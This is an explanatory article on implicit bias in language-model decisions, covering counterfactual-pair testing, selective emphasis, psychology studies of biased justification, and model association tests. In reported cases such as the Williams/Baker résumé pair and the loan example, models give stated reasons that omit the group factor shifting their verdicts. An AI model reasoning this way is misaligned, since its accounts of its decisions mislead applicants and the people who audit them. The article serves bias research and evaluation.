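# Implicit bias in language-model decisions: selective emphasis of negative traits despite instructions to be fair

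## What does it mean to be biased through emphasis?

Implicit bias in a language model's decisions is unequal treatment of people that does not show in the model's stated views or reasons. Recruitment platforms use language models to screen job applicants, and researchers have tested them on loan applications and university admissions. A model can treat two groups differently without writing anything false or rude about either. One way is selective emphasis, which means naming, stressing or weighting true negative (or positive) facts more for one group than for another. For example, a model might dwell on the gaps in one applicant's record and pass over the same gaps in another's.

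"Bias" here refers to a pattern in decisions, whether or not it is intended. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) use the word for any systematic shift in decisions caused by an attribute in the input, and they leave open whether a given shift is unfair. For example, they found that hiring decisions were affected by ability in Spanish, which only some jobs need. A neutral word for the same thing is *leaning*, meaning a model's measurable tendency to treat a group better or worse when all else is equal. The group that does worse varies by model and task, and in many recent hiring tests it is men or white applicants.

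### How a model scores a person

A user gives a model a prompt (the text the model receives) containing a file about a person and instructions, and the model returns an assessment, a score or a verdict. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) used this setup to study hiring. The prompt first told the model that it was a candidate screening agent, then gave an anti-bias instruction, which is text telling the model not to let characteristics such as race or gender affect its decision. The job description came next, sometimes with pages about the company's culture, followed by the résumé. Some prompts ended with a warning that only about the top tenth of applicants should get through. The model answered yes or no, in some runs after writing a sentence or two of reasoning, called its *stated reasoning* or chain of thought.

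A prompt like this doesn't specify how much a degree counts relative to a year of experience, or how serious a weakness must be to justify rejecting an application. Those judgments happen inside the model, and the user sees only the output.

Researchers test whether group membership affects a decision by building a *counterfactual pair*, which is two inputs that are identical except for a cue to group membership, such as a name. Arcuschin and colleagues changed "Neil" to "Neila" in some pairs and "He/him" to "She/her" in others, then ran both versions and compared the verdicts. The *decision gap* is the difference, in percentage points, between the two sides' rates of favourable decisions over many pairs.

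Suppose a researcher runs 1,000 pairs. The model says yes to both versions in 380 of them and no to both in 560. In 45 pairs it accepts only the version with a woman's name, and in 15 only the version with a man's. Women then get an interview 42.5% of the time and men 39.5%, a decision gap of 3 points in favour of women. Only the 60 split pairs contribute anything to that figure, since the other 940 cancel out:

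decision gap = (45 − 15) / 1,000 = 3 points

McNemar's test, the usual significance check, also uses only the split pairs. It compares their split with what 60 tosses of a fair coin would plausibly give, and 45 against 15 is clearly more lopsided than that. If the split had been 31 against 29, the model would still have reversed itself 60 times, but there would be no evidence that it leaned either way.

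Gaps of about this size are realistic. Arcuschin and colleagues report hiring gaps of roughly 3 to 5 points, and Karvonen and Marks measured gaps of up to 12 points in more elaborate settings.

Testing with counterfactual pairs has two limits. First, a cue can signal more than group membership. In some runs, Karvonen and Marks signalled race through college affiliation, comparing Howard and Morehouse with Georgetown and Emory, and they acknowledge that a college may also signal prestige or region. Second, a counterfactual pair can only detect effects that depend on the cue. Some rules apply identically to everyone but still exclude one group more often, which US employment law treats as disparate impact. A model that followed such a rule exactly would have a decision gap of zero.

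### Two meanings of "implicit bias"

Psychologists have used the phrase for two different things, and the difference matters a good deal once the decision-maker is a machine.

Implicit bias can mean a score on an association test. In the best-known one, the Implicit Association Test, people use two keys to sort words or pictures as fast as they can. In one round, "young" shares a key with "good" and "elderly" shares a key with "bad", and in another round the pairing is reversed. The reasoning is that someone who sorts faster in the first round associates good things more strongly with youth than with old age. Many writers treat the score as a measure of that person's implicit bias.

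*Implicit Bias ≠ Bias on Implicit Measures* (Gawronski, Ledgerwood and Eastwick, 2022) uses the other meaning, in which implicit bias is an unconscious effect of social category cues on behaviour. They argue that test scores don't meet this definition because people are aware of the bias the tests measure. Most people notice during the test that one pairing is harder for them. In experiments by the psychologist Adam Hahn and colleagues, participants could predict their own scores beforehand, with a median correlation of about .65 between prediction and result. Gawronski and colleagues also object to treating implicit bias as a thing inside a person that explains biased behaviour. That explanation is circular if the behaviour is the only evidence that the thing exists.

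The tests also predict behaviour weakly. Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues (2018), in *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior*, pooled 217 research reports with 36,071 participants. With self-reported attitudes held constant, a person who scored one standard deviation higher on the test was, on average, only 0.14 standard deviations higher on the behaviour. Results varied widely with study method, from a mean correlation of .37 under the most favourable methods to almost zero (.02) under the least favourable.

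Later work has cast doubt on how well the tests predict behaviour. *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes* (Axt, Connor and colleagues, 2026) reports an adversarial collaboration, a study that researchers who disagree design together, with 2,114 White Americans. Indirect measures such as association tests explained about 2.5% of the variation in discriminatory behaviour beyond what self-report explained, while self-report explained about 45%. *Relative effects of implicit and explicit attitudes on behavior* (2025), a meta-analysis, likewise found a larger effect for the attitudes people state openly, though the effects of both kinds of attitude were small. The tests do pick up something, but a recruiter's score is unlikely to settle whether that recruiter will mark down a particular résumé.

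Researchers have given language models association tests too, but the behavioural meaning of implicit bias is the useful one here because the decision is what affects an applicant. That meaning needs one change, because "unaware" does not carry over to models. Awareness is hard enough to establish in people. Gawronski and colleagues point out that someone who denies being influenced by race may be unaware of it or may be saving face. For a model, there is no agreed way to check awareness, and it is unclear what researchers should look for. They can check the text, so for models, "unaware of the influence" becomes "the influence does not show in the stated reasons".

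Arcuschin and colleagues turn this into an automated test. They call a factor an *unverbalised bias* if it shifts the model's decisions by more than chance would, and if the model cites it in no more than 30% of its responses in the pairs where the verdict flipped. A mention counts as citing the factor even if the model brings up religion, for example, only to dismiss it as irrelevant. They treat the stated reasoning as another output and don't assume it records how the model reached its answer, so the definition applies whether or not the omission amounts to concealment.

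*The "implicit bias" wording is a relic*, a psychology commentary on the argument of Gawronski and colleagues, proposes replacing "implicit bias" with "unconscious social categorization effect." The new term may well be tidier for people, but for models it brings back the problematic word "unconscious."

### How true statements can carry a bias

In *Implicit Bias and Anti-Discrimination Policy*, a paper for policy-makers, Gawronski, Ledgerwood and Eastwick (2020) describe two mechanisms that produce biased decisions without anyone stating a prejudice. One is *biased weighting*, which means weighting the same strength or weakness differently depending on whose it is. For example, an interviewer who already prefers a male candidate may decide that his better grades matter more than a female candidate's longer experience. If their records had been swapped, the interviewer would have decided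 that experience mattered more. Experiments have found this effect in people.

*Biased interpretation* means reading the same ambiguous fact more harshly or more kindly depending on whom it concerns. Gawronski and colleagues imagine two employees, Mark and Maria, who both get angry at a colleague over a missed deadline. Their manager sees Mark as assertive and Maria as volatile, then promotes Mark for being more assertive. The manager may have applied the promotion criteria consistently, but had already inferred different traits from the same behaviour. Biased interpretation requires ambiguity, so a teacher's view of a pupil can affect the mark on an English essay more than the mark on a maths exam.

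Bias can enter a written assessment that ends in a verdict in two more ways. The writer may mention a fault in one person's assessment but omit the same fault from another's, or may set a higher pass mark for one person than for another. Either can bias the verdict even if the writer doesn't distort the weight or meaning of any fact.

Karvonen and Marks show a pair of outputs in which all of these seem to occur together. They gave Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet the same résumé under two names, Tamika Williams (she/her) and Todd Baker (he/him). The job was in IT at Meta, with more than 200 applicants for 20 interviews. The model accepted Williams and rejected Baker.

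Both write-ups list about twenty years in IT, an engineering degree and experience of leading people as strengths, and the military background and résumé format as concerns. Only Baker's mentions that the candidate has not specified a location, although Williams's résumé didn't give one either. Williams's write-up describes her military experience as a source of "transferable" skills and her "format issues" as something to see past. Baker's treats his military experience as a reason to doubt him and lists his "outdated resume format" first among the reasons against him. Both mention the 200 applicants, but Baker has to show that he belongs in the top 10% of them, while Williams only has to be worth interviewing.

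Each of those remarks is defensible. But this is a single pair that the researchers chose as an illustration, and its names differ in both race and gender. Some of the contrast may also be luck, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt on different runs. The pair still matters because, in the setting it came from, the model recommended Black and female candidates for interview 10 to 11 points more often than white and male ones.

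Arcuschin and colleagues found something similar when the same model acted as a loan officer. Two applications had identical finances and differed only in one sentence about the applicant's religion. The model rejected one, citing the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern, and approved the other on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed that ratio. Across 2,500 pairs, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, a net difference of about 90 loans. It is hard to say whether the model read the ratio differently or only weighted it differently, because the two are not clearly distinct in running prose.

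### A worked example

Weighting the same traits differently can change a decision. Suppose an applicant has two strengths, worth +2 and +3, and two weaknesses, worth −2 and −1, and passes with any total above zero. If the assessor multiplies every strength by 0.8 and every weakness by 1.5 for members of some group, an applicant from that group with these traits scores −0.5 instead of +2 and fails.

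| | Even weighting | Skewed weighting |
|---|---|---|
| First strength | +2 | +1.6 |
| Second strength | +3 | +2.4 |
| First weakness | −2 | −3.0 |
| Second weakness | −1 | −1.5 |
| Total | +2 | −0.5 |
| Verdict | Pass | Fail |

The applicant fails, even though every fact on the list is still true. It takes two modest distortions in the same direction to change the verdict, because shrinking the strengths alone leaves a total of +1 and inflating the weaknesses alone leaves +0.5.

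The other routes lead to the same result. Leaving the larger strength out of the assessment brings the total to −1. So does treating the smaller strength as a mild fault, which changes its score from +2 to −1, just as long military service can be recast as a poor cultural fit. The last route keeps the total accurate but raises the pass mark to +3.

A stronger applicant, with strengths adding up to 8 and the same weaknesses, would still pass comfortably, with a skewed total of 6.4 − 4.5 = +1.9. The skew applies to everyone in the group but changes the verdict only for people near the pass mark, so a decision gap of a few points can accompany a much more widespread difference in how the model rates people. A language model may not add up scores this way, but the arithmetic shows how uneven emphasis affects a result, whatever produces it.

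A careful reader who received only the right-hand column, written out as two paragraphs of prose, could check every claim against the file, find them all accurate, and have nothing to object to. The assessor may just be strict about weaknesses, as many fair assessors are. There is also no official table of correct weights. *Reducing discrimination* (2019) notes that admissions officers have to combine test scores with grades, and recommendation letters with personal essays, which come on different scales and in different formats. *Detecting Gender Discrimination* (2026) notes more generally that evidence for or against discrimination in a specific case is often ambiguous.

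The left-hand column reveals the skew because it shows the same file under another name. This comparison is hard to get from human assessors, because a recruiter who has read a résumé once can't read it afresh. Gawronski and colleagues suggest that decision-makers imagine the qualifications swapped and ask whether their preference would change. They think this can expose biased weighting but will seldom expose biased interpretation, since the person imagining the swap starts from a reading that is already slanted. With a model, a researcher can run the second version in a fresh session that contains no trace of the first, so biased interpretation will affect the decision just as biased weighting would. The gap between the two decisions then gives the combined effect of all the routes. To tell the routes apart, the researcher has to compare which faults the two texts mention and how they interpret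 them.

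## How do people justify biased choices?

Someone who has judged one version of a counterfactual pair can't judge the other independently, so psychologists randomly assign each participant to one version and compare the groups' decisions. In the most useful of these experiments, they also asked participants for their reasons. Participants seldom mentioned gender or race and usually cited a real qualification.

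### Citing whichever qualification the favourite has

Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004), in *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*, asked participants to choose between a man and a woman for a stereotypically male job. In one version the man had more education and the woman had more experience, and in another this was reversed. Participants tended to prefer the man in both versions, and they cited whichever qualification favored him as the reason.

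The paper calls this *casuistry*, meaning specious reasoning that makes a questionable choice look acceptable. The researchers argue that participants inflated the value of whatever their favourite was better at, which made them appear unbiased to themselves and others. This biased weighting can occur even when people read both files accurately.

Each participant saw only one version, so none had to contradict himself, and many people sincerely value experience over education. But chance should have spread those people evenly across the groups, so the importance participants attached to education shouldn't have depended, as it did, on whether a man or a woman had more of it.

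The six studies covered both hiring and college admissions, and both gender and race. In the admissions studies, participants sometimes preferred the Black applicant, and those who did emphasised whichever credential he was stronger in. *Mixed Motives and Racial Bias* (Norton, Sommers and colleagues, 2006) likewise found that participants favoured Black candidates in hypothetical admissions decisions and gave nonracial reasons for their choice. Participants' level of prejudice predicted both whom they chose and how they justified it.

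Participants who favoured Black applicants could have said they wanted more Black students at the college, since affirmative action has open defenders. That they cited grades instead suggests that people are uncomfortable giving race as a reason in either direction. In *Colorblindness and Diversity*, Norton, Vandello and colleagues (2007) found another sign of this discomfort. When white participants had to make several selections, they preferred to appear colour-blind by picking a racially mixed set of candidates regardless of their specific qualifications, even though this requires looking at race.

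*Mixed Motives and Racial Bias* gives some evidence that participants did not simply choose first and make up an excuse when a researcher asked for one. In its second study, the justifications also arose naturally while participants evaluated the candidates. A participant could then honestly remember weighing the grades and being persuaded by them. The memory would be accurate, but it would leave out why grades had seemed so important that day.

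### Changing the job to fit the applicant

If people adjust their standards to suit a favourite, fixing the standards in advance should stop them. Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) tested this in the last of the three experiments in *Constructed Criteria*.

The first experiment used two profiles of applicants for police chief. One was streetwise but had little formal education, and the other was well educated but had little experience on the street. The researchers varied whether a man or a woman had each profile. Participants rated how important various qualities were for the job and how far the applicants had them.

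Participants favoured the man for police chief and treated whatever credentials he had as the ones the job required. However, they did not rate him as tougher or better educated than a woman with the same profile. This suggests that bias affected how they weighted the credentials rather than how they interpreted them, since biased interpretation would have shown up in their ratings of the applicants.

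In the second experiment, the vacancy was for a professor of women's studies, and participants instead favoured the woman and adjusted the criteria to suit her. A general preference for men can't explain both results. Participants seem to have assumed that a particular gender belonged in each job, then defined merit to favour the candidate of that gender.

In the third experiment, participants committed to hiring criteria before they learned the applicant's gender, and the discrimination disappeared. This suggests that the freedom to adjust the criteria helped produce the bias. If the criteria had only been a cover story for a decision already made for other reasons, participants could still have made the same decision, though it would have been harder to explain. But committing to criteria may instead have made participants more careful in general, or more worried about looking inconsistent.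 Either would reduce bias, so the result doesn't show that shifting criteria caused it.

Uhlmann and Cohen also asked participants how objective they thought they had been. Those who felt most objective were the most biased. Shifting the criteria may produce this feeling, since a person who has just matched an applicant to a list of requirements has reason to feel rigorous. Feeling objective may also increase bias. In a 2007 follow-up, they prompted some participants to think of themselves as objective, and those participants then relied more on their sexist beliefs. People who are confident in their own objectivity may treat their beliefs as evidence that those beliefs are true.

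### Bias in borderline cases

A hiring criterion is easiest to bend when a candidate's file doesn't clearly settle the decision. Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio built their theory of racial discrimination, *aversive racism*, around this point. It concerns white people who sincerely support equality and consider themselves unprejudiced, but who also have negative feelings about Black people, often without realising it. According to the theory, they avoid discriminating when the right answer is obvious, because they would notice themselves doing it, but discriminate when something other than race could explain the decision.

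Dovidio and Gaertner (2000), in *Aversive Racism and Selection Decisions*, tested this with 194 white students at an American college, 112 of them in 1988–89 and 82 in 1998–99. Each student read excerpts from an interview with one candidate for a new peer counselling programme and decided whether to recommend him. The excerpts presented the candidate as strong, ambiguous or weak, though the differences on paper were quite small. The interviewer asked what he would do if a female student came to him because she was pregnant. The strong candidate would explain her options and ask if she wanted the number of the health centre. The ambiguous one would only ask if she wanted the number. The weak one would tell her the matter was too personal and she must talk to her parents.

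The candidate's list of activities revealed his race. Black candidates belonged to the Black Student Union and white candidates to a fraternity. These are the percentages of students who recommended each candidate:

| Candidate's merit | Black candidate | White candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 91% | 85% |
| Ambiguous | 45% | 76% |
| Weak | 13% | 6% |

The differences between Black and white candidates could be due to chance when the candidates were strong or weak, but the gap was 31 points when they were ambiguous. Yet students rated Black and white candidates' qualifications about equally, so race seems to have affected how much weight students gave the qualifications rather than how good they thought the qualifications were. Dovidio and Gaertner suggest that white candidates got the benefit of the doubt.

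The students also rated how strongly they recommended the candidate, from 1 to 10. Black candidates averaged lower than white ones only among ambiguous candidates, at 4.82 against 5.91. Strong Black candidates averaged 7.18 against 6.52 for strong white ones, and weak Black candidates 3.50 against 2.81. This pattern supports the theory's claim that bias appears only when there is an excuse for it. The ratings are a better test of that claim than the percentages, because a uniform penalty against Black candidates would have lowered all their ratings but changed verdicts only near the pass mark.

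The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Only 66 students saw an ambiguous candidate, and the percentages work out at 15 of 33 recommending the Black candidate and 25 of 33 the white one, a difference of ten people. A standard 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 8 to 53 percentage points, so the true effect could be modest or very large. The cue for race is also imperfect, because a fraternity and a political student group may suggest different personalities as well as different races, and personality matters in a counsellor. But the Black candidates did not do worse at every level of merit, which weakens this objection.

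Average agreement with three prejudiced statements fell from 1.84 in the earlier sample to 1.54 in the later one, on a scale where 1 meant strong disagreement. The gap in recommendations did not shrink detectably. Dovidio and Gaertner conclude that subtle discrimination can persist while open prejudice declines, though samples this small could easily fail to show a moderate improvement. Open prejudice still mattered, since students who expressed more of it recommended Black candidates less strongly.

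Hodson, Dovidio and Gaertner (2002), in *Processes in Racial Discrimination*, examined how people weigh conflicting qualifications. White participants judged university applicants who were strong on either grades or test scores and weak on the other. Those who favoured a white applicant over a similarly qualified Black one justified the choice with whatever supported it, such as the white applicant's grades. Those who favoured the Black applicant justified their choice the same way, relying just as much on nonracial criteria. Casuistry is probably easiest when credentials conflict, because there is no agreed way to weigh one against the other.

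Bias is not always strongest when an applicant's qualifications are mixed. Levin's *Social Psychological Evidence on Race and Racism* reviews two studies with different results. In a personnel study by Dovidio, white applicants had an advantage when the information about applicants was mixed, but not when it was all good or all bad. In a 1982 admissions study by Kline and Dovidio, discrimination was greatest among highly qualified applicants. Evaluators thought well of the strong Black applicants but even better of the strong white ones, and the bias grew when they judged qualities that the application gave little information about.

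That last detail may reconcile the studies. Evaluators may discriminate wherever they have room for judgment, and even an excellent file can leave such room on matters it doesn't cover. But this theory can explain a gap among borderline applicants in one experiment and among the best applicants in another, so researchers need a way to use it to predict where the gap will appear.

### Race-neutral reasons for removing jurors

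In US jury selection, the law depends on people's stated reasons. Lawyers can use peremptory challenges to remove some prospective jurors without explanation. In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), the Supreme Court barred them from removing jurors because of their race. If the other side objects to a challenge, the lawyer may have to give a race-neutral reason, and the judge decides whether it is genuine. The procedure assumes that a judge who hears the reason can tell whether race was involved.

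Sommers and Norton (2007), in *Race-Based Judgments, Race-Neutral Justifications*, tested that assumption on college students, law students and practising lawyers. Participants took the role of a prosecutor in the trial of a Black defendant and had to remove one of two prospective jurors. One was familiar with police misconduct and the other was sceptical about statistics, either of which could reasonably worry a prosecutor. The researchers varied which juror was Black, and participants were more likely to remove a given juror when he was Black.

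Almost nobody cited race as the main reason for their choice. According to *Negotiating peremptory challenges*, a law article that discusses the experiment, 96% of participants gave the first juror's familiarity with police misconduct or the second juror's scepticism about statistics as their most important reason. Participants avoided mentioning race even when they didn't know about the *Batson* rule, so fear of breaking it can't be the whole explanation. The article concludes that a judge has only a remote chance of working out a lawyer's true intent from the reason given. That seems right for a single challenge, but a judge who could see hundreds of a prosecutor's challenges would be in a better position, much as the researchers were.

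These results don't show that the participants were deceiving themselves. Jury research has found that Black jurors are less likely than white jurors to convict, particularly when the defendant is Black, so a prosecutor may have a tactical motive for removing them and know not to state it. One participant may sincerely believe that the juror's views on police misconduct determined the choice, while another may cite the same views, which the juror does hold, as a pretext.

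A later pair of studies suggests a smaller effect. In the first study of *The Influence of Racial Bias on Jury Selection and Potential Consequences*, 336 participants played the prosecutor. They were only slightly more likely to exclude a Black juror than a white one, and they too gave race-neutral reasons. When the researchers warned participants not to use race, the difference disappeared. That result may not hold in court, where lawyers are already banned from using race and want to win.

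The warning result does fit earlier work on verdicts. Sommers and Ellsworth, in *Race in the Courtroom*, compared the judgments of white and Black mock jurors in interracial cases. White jurors treated Black and white defendants alike when the trial made race an obvious issue, and were harsher on Black defendants when it didn't. According to the aversive-racism account, white jurors guard against their own bias when race is an obvious issue. Researchers who draw attention to race to study discrimination may therefore suppress some of it.

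### How well the findings hold up

Many of these results come from a few dozen students per condition. Small samples give imprecise estimates, as with the ten people in Dovidio and Gaertner's study. Published effects from small samples also tend to be exaggerated, because journals prefer statistically significant results and a small experiment reaches significance only if it happens to find a large difference. Several of the effects were also strongest in some participants or appeared only for some applicants, and each extra way of dividing the data makes a chance pattern more likely.

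Tierney, Hardy and colleagues (2020), in *Creative destruction in science*, tested part of this literature much more rigorously. They combined the police chief experiment with the 2007 experiment on feeling objective, used a large sample, and registered their predictions in advance. Uhlmann was on the team, so it is difficult to blame the outcome on hostile or clumsy replicators. The researchers repeated the original procedures and added new conditions so they could see whether another theory did better if the original failed.

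The original effects failed to replicate, and several reversed:

| | Original experiments | Tierney and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of police chief | Favoured men | Male evaluators favoured women; female evaluators had no consistent preference |
| Hiring criteria | Shifted to suit the man | No overall shift |
| Ratings of the applicants' traits | No gender difference | No gender difference |
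| Evaluators who saw themselves as objective | More biased against women | Chose criteria that favoured women |
| Prompting evaluators to feel objective | More discrimination against women | Male evaluators rated women more favourably |
| Committing to criteria first | Removed the bias | Not tested |

The reversal in the first row was small. Male evaluators favoured women by 0.128 standard deviations, while female evaluators favoured men by 0.018, which is close to zero. In one analysis, female evaluators showed the old pattern of stereotype-based discrimination against women, but the result did not hold in other reasonable analyses of the data.

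The only original result that held in the replication was that participants rated the applicants' traits equally. This result was more informative in 2005, when participants favoured men despite the equal ratings, so the preference had to come from something other than the trait ratings. The replication found no preference for men, so equal ratings are what one would expect from fair evaluators.

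The team asked 194 scientists to forecast the results, and 184 predicted that male evaluators would discriminate against women. The average forecast was a gap of 0.357 standard deviations in favour of men. Nearly all the forecasters got the direction wrong, whether they relied on published studies, their own impressions of the world, or something else.

Tierney and colleagues consider two explanations for the men's preference for women. People who reject sexism may favour women to correct an injustice, or participants may recognise this kind of study and avoid answers that look sexist. Both explanations have some support, since participants who strongly rejected sexist beliefs and those who had taken part in similar studies tended to favour women. But men showed this preference more than women did, and men are on average less supportive of feminism and more afraid of appearing sexist. That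 makes worry about appearances the more likely explanation, and the researchers lean towards it too. If they are right, the experiment is weak evidence of how the same men would make real hiring decisions when researchers aren't watching.

One new condition gave partial support to the older theory. Before evaluating the applicants, some participants had their self-image threatened and others had it affirmed. Men whose self-image was threatened became less favourable to women, but still did not prefer men. Tierney and colleagues speculate that a wish not to seem sexist conflicts with a defensive bias that emerges under threat, but say the idea needs proper testing.

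Evaluators who thought themselves objective tilted the standards towards women, not towards men as *Constructed Criteria* predicted. Norton and colleagues had found the same flexibility in admissions, where participants could inflate a Black applicant's credentials as readily as others inflated a man's. People with a preference may adjust their criteria to suit it, and that preference may have changed between 2005 and 2020. But this explanation relies on a subgroup in a study that found no overall shift in criteria, so it calls for as much caution as the subgroup findings in the original papers.

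The replication covered only one job and one social category, and it did not repeat the studies on race, admissions or juries. It also did not repeat the experiment in which participants committed to criteria before learning the applicant's gender, so the most direct evidence that shifting criteria cause discrimination still comes from the original paper.

The closest thing to a retest is a study on a different subject. Charles Ebersole, a member of the replication team, had asked people in 2019 to evaluate studies comparing home care with day care for children. Some first had to say which research method they considered more valid. The others tended to reject the method of whichever study contradicted their beliefs, and committing to a method beforehand removed that tendency. This supports the idea that people bend standards less once they have stated them, though judging research on child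 care is very different from judging a person.

Tierney and colleagues reanalysed Ebersole's data to find out whether people were defending what they wanted to be true or what they already thought was true. The two usually coincide, so they looked at people who believed that home care was better but used day care or expected to, and so had reason to hope that the evidence would favour day care. An earlier, smaller study had found that such hopes influenced people's judgements more than their beliefs did, but in the larger sample beliefs had more influence. If hiring works the same way, an evaluator may overvalue the man's experience just because they expect him to be the better candidate, even if they don't want him to get the job.

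## Which groups do models lean against, and why?

Men preferred the male candidate in the original police chief experiment, but preferred the female one when researchers repeated it. Tests of language models have found a similar reversal. A 2023 model selected more white and male applicants for callbacks, while most later models either favour Black and female applicants or show no clear gap. Yet some of these newer models still follow old stereotypes when a prompt only implies someone's group.

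### Associations in models that reject stereotypes

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, first gave standard bias tests to GPT-4, then a leading OpenAI model. One test pairs passages with questions they don't give enough information to answer, such as which of two unemployed people, one Black and one white, hadn't worked hard enough to keep their job. GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time. It also overwhelmingly disagreed with statements such as "women are bad at managing people".

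They then tested GPT-4 and seven other models indirectly, with a version of the Implicit Association Test that doesn't need reaction times. The prompt contains a shuffled list of words and two labels, and the model writes one label after each word. To test for the stereotype that science is for boys, the labels were words such as "girl" and "boy", and the list mixed humanities subjects with sciences. The score is:

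bias = (share of the "girl" words that are humanities) + (share of the "boy" words that are sciences) − 1

A score of 0 means no pattern, and 1 means that the model gave every word the stereotypical label. In one response, GPT-4 labeled five humanities and two sciences "girl", and five sciences and two humanities "boy". The score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. In another response, it wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, for a score of 1.

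On average, the models showed bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes tested. The bias was strongest for race, followed by gender, health and religion. It did not always run against the disadvantaged group, since the models associated gay people with positive words and showed no bias against Asian or Hispanic names. Larger models tended to show more bias than smaller ones.

A likely reason for the mismatch is that developers train models to reject prejudiced statements, and a word list doesn't look like one. Refusals fit this explanation, since models refused about 20% of the time when Bai and colleagues asked them to make decisions about people, but never refused the word test.

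In the relative decision test, the model had to match two people with two roles. For example, GPT-4 wrote short profiles of Julia and Ben, a young married couple, then had to suggest which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which one on management. It tended to give Julia the wedding workshop. It also tended to recommend Black candidates for a secretary's job and white candidates for an executive's. The models made more stereotypical than counter-stereotypical choices in 19 of 21 categories, though less consistently than in the word test. They made unfavourable choices about older managers and people with mental illnesses, slightly favoured Christians over Muslims and Jews, and favoured gay candidates.

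Bai and colleagues also checked whether the word test predicts the decisions. They had GPT-4 do both in a single prompt, and found that each one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. But the word list was in GPT-4's context when it made the decision, so it may simply have stayed consistent with the list. Bai and colleagues also acknowledge that the decisions closely mirrored the word lists, which makes the result weak evidence of how a model will treat a CV.

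Nobody gets rejected in the relative decision test either, because the model has to give each person one of the roles. The profiles give it little reason to prefer one arrangement over another. When Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 yes-or-no questions about one person at a time, it was less biased. For example, it endorsed women studying science about 91% of the time, compared with 100% for women studying humanities.

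### When "black" means a colour

Some of the racial bias in these word tests may come from an ambiguity, because "black" and "white" are also colours. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3 70B, one before and one after *alignment training*, the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. They either asked the model whether it agreed that "black" went with negative words, guilt or weapons, or had it pair the words itself. The table gives the percentage of responses biased against "black":

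| Task | Before alignment | After alignment | Unbiased result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree or disagree with a pairing | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Pair the words | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

Alignment nearly eliminated agreement with the stereotype but made the model's own pairings more stereotypical. However, the result depended heavily on how the labels were worded. When the prompt made clear that "black" and "white" were colours, the aligned model's result was 93.6%, almost the same as with no clarification. When Sun and colleagues used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, it was 38.5%, so the model leaned slightly against the white names.

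They then took the internal activations of a smaller version, Llama 3 8B, for "black" and "white" in the word-pairing prompts and copied them into a separate question, which asked whether a masked word referred to race or colour. The aligned model's activations shifted the answer towards colour. Activations from prompts with racial names shifted it towards race. The unaligned model's activations did not strongly favour either answer.

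Sun and colleagues propose that the model suppresses stereotypes only when it represents the topic as race. To test this, they replaced the activations for the two words with ones from the phrase "Race: black and white". Biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%, a little over halfway to 50%. This is good causal evidence that failing to represent race contributes to the effect, but it can't be the whole explanation, since the rate stayed well above 50%.

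It's less clear how much of this is bias against Black people. A model may pair "black" with "awful" because the colour has negative associations in English, as in "black mood". With names, which CVs usually include, the aligned model did not lean against Black people at all.

### Hints instead of labels

A file can also reveal someone's group through details about their life. In one example from *ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer a question about a "Muslim" or someone named "Mohammed" but gave a stereotyped answer about someone who prays five times a day.

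Vedula and colleagues' benchmark pairs short stories about two people with questions the stories don't answer, such as which person has trouble remembering things. The correct response is "unknown". One version of that story describes an old man and a younger one. The other calls them Person A and Person B, and adds that A has wrinkles and B has smooth skin. The researchers asked 110 people which group each detail suggested, and kept the 60 of 140 details on which people largely agreed. They had to drop race because no detail meant to suggest it met that standard.

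Eight models with publicly downloadable weights correctly answered "unknown" 87% of the time when the story named the group, but only 27% of the time when it hinted at the group. Their average bias score rose from 0.05 to 0.31. The score multiplies how often a model guesses by how far its guesses lean towards the stereotype, so 0.31 here means roughly seven in ten guesses were stereotypical. When the added details were irrelevant, such as a blue pen, the models answered "unknown" at least 93% of the time, so the extra sentences alone didn't cause the guessing.

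Caste had the highest average score, at 0.60, followed by socioeconomic status (0.43), age (0.30), region (0.15) and religion (0.11). Vedula and colleagues describe gender as the least affected category, though three of the eight models scored above 0.3 on it. Fairness researchers have studied gender far more than caste, which may be why models handle it better.

The three proprietary models did much better. When the story hinted at the group, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a bias score of 0.10, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 0.03 and GPT-5-mini 0.09. GPT-5-mini still guessed more than half the time, but its guesses went against the stereotype almost as often as with it. These are small, cheap models tested on only 600 samples, so the results are a limited guide to how their makers' best models behave.

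When the story contained the answer, the open-weight models' average bias from hints fell to 0.03. The students in Dovidio and Gaertner's study likewise discriminated only when a candidate's merits were ambiguous. Hiring decisions fall between the clear and ambiguous cases, since a CV contains plenty of evidence but rarely settles who should get the job.

### Hiring tests that favour women

In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models a job description and two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked which candidate was better qualified. The models saw each pair twice, with the names swapped the second time, so neither gender had better CVs overall. Across 70 occupations, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and every model favoured women.

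| What the model received | Result |
|---|---|
| Two CVs with gendered names | Chose the woman 56.9% of the time |
| The same, plus a line stating gender | Chose the woman 58.9% of the time |
| Two CVs labelled "Candidate A" and "Candidate B", with the labels balanced by gender | No gender gap |
| One CV to score from 1 to 10 | Scored women higher by 0.09 standard deviations |

The preference almost disappeared when models scored one CV at a time, and no individual model showed a significant gap. A score out of ten is coarse, so two similar CVs will often get the same score. In a comparison, the model has to pick a winner, and when the CVs are as closely matched as these were, even a very weak preference can decide the choice. Other irrelevant factors, such as the order of the CVs, can also decide it. The models chose whichever candidate came first in the prompt 63.5% of the time, a bigger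 effect than gender.

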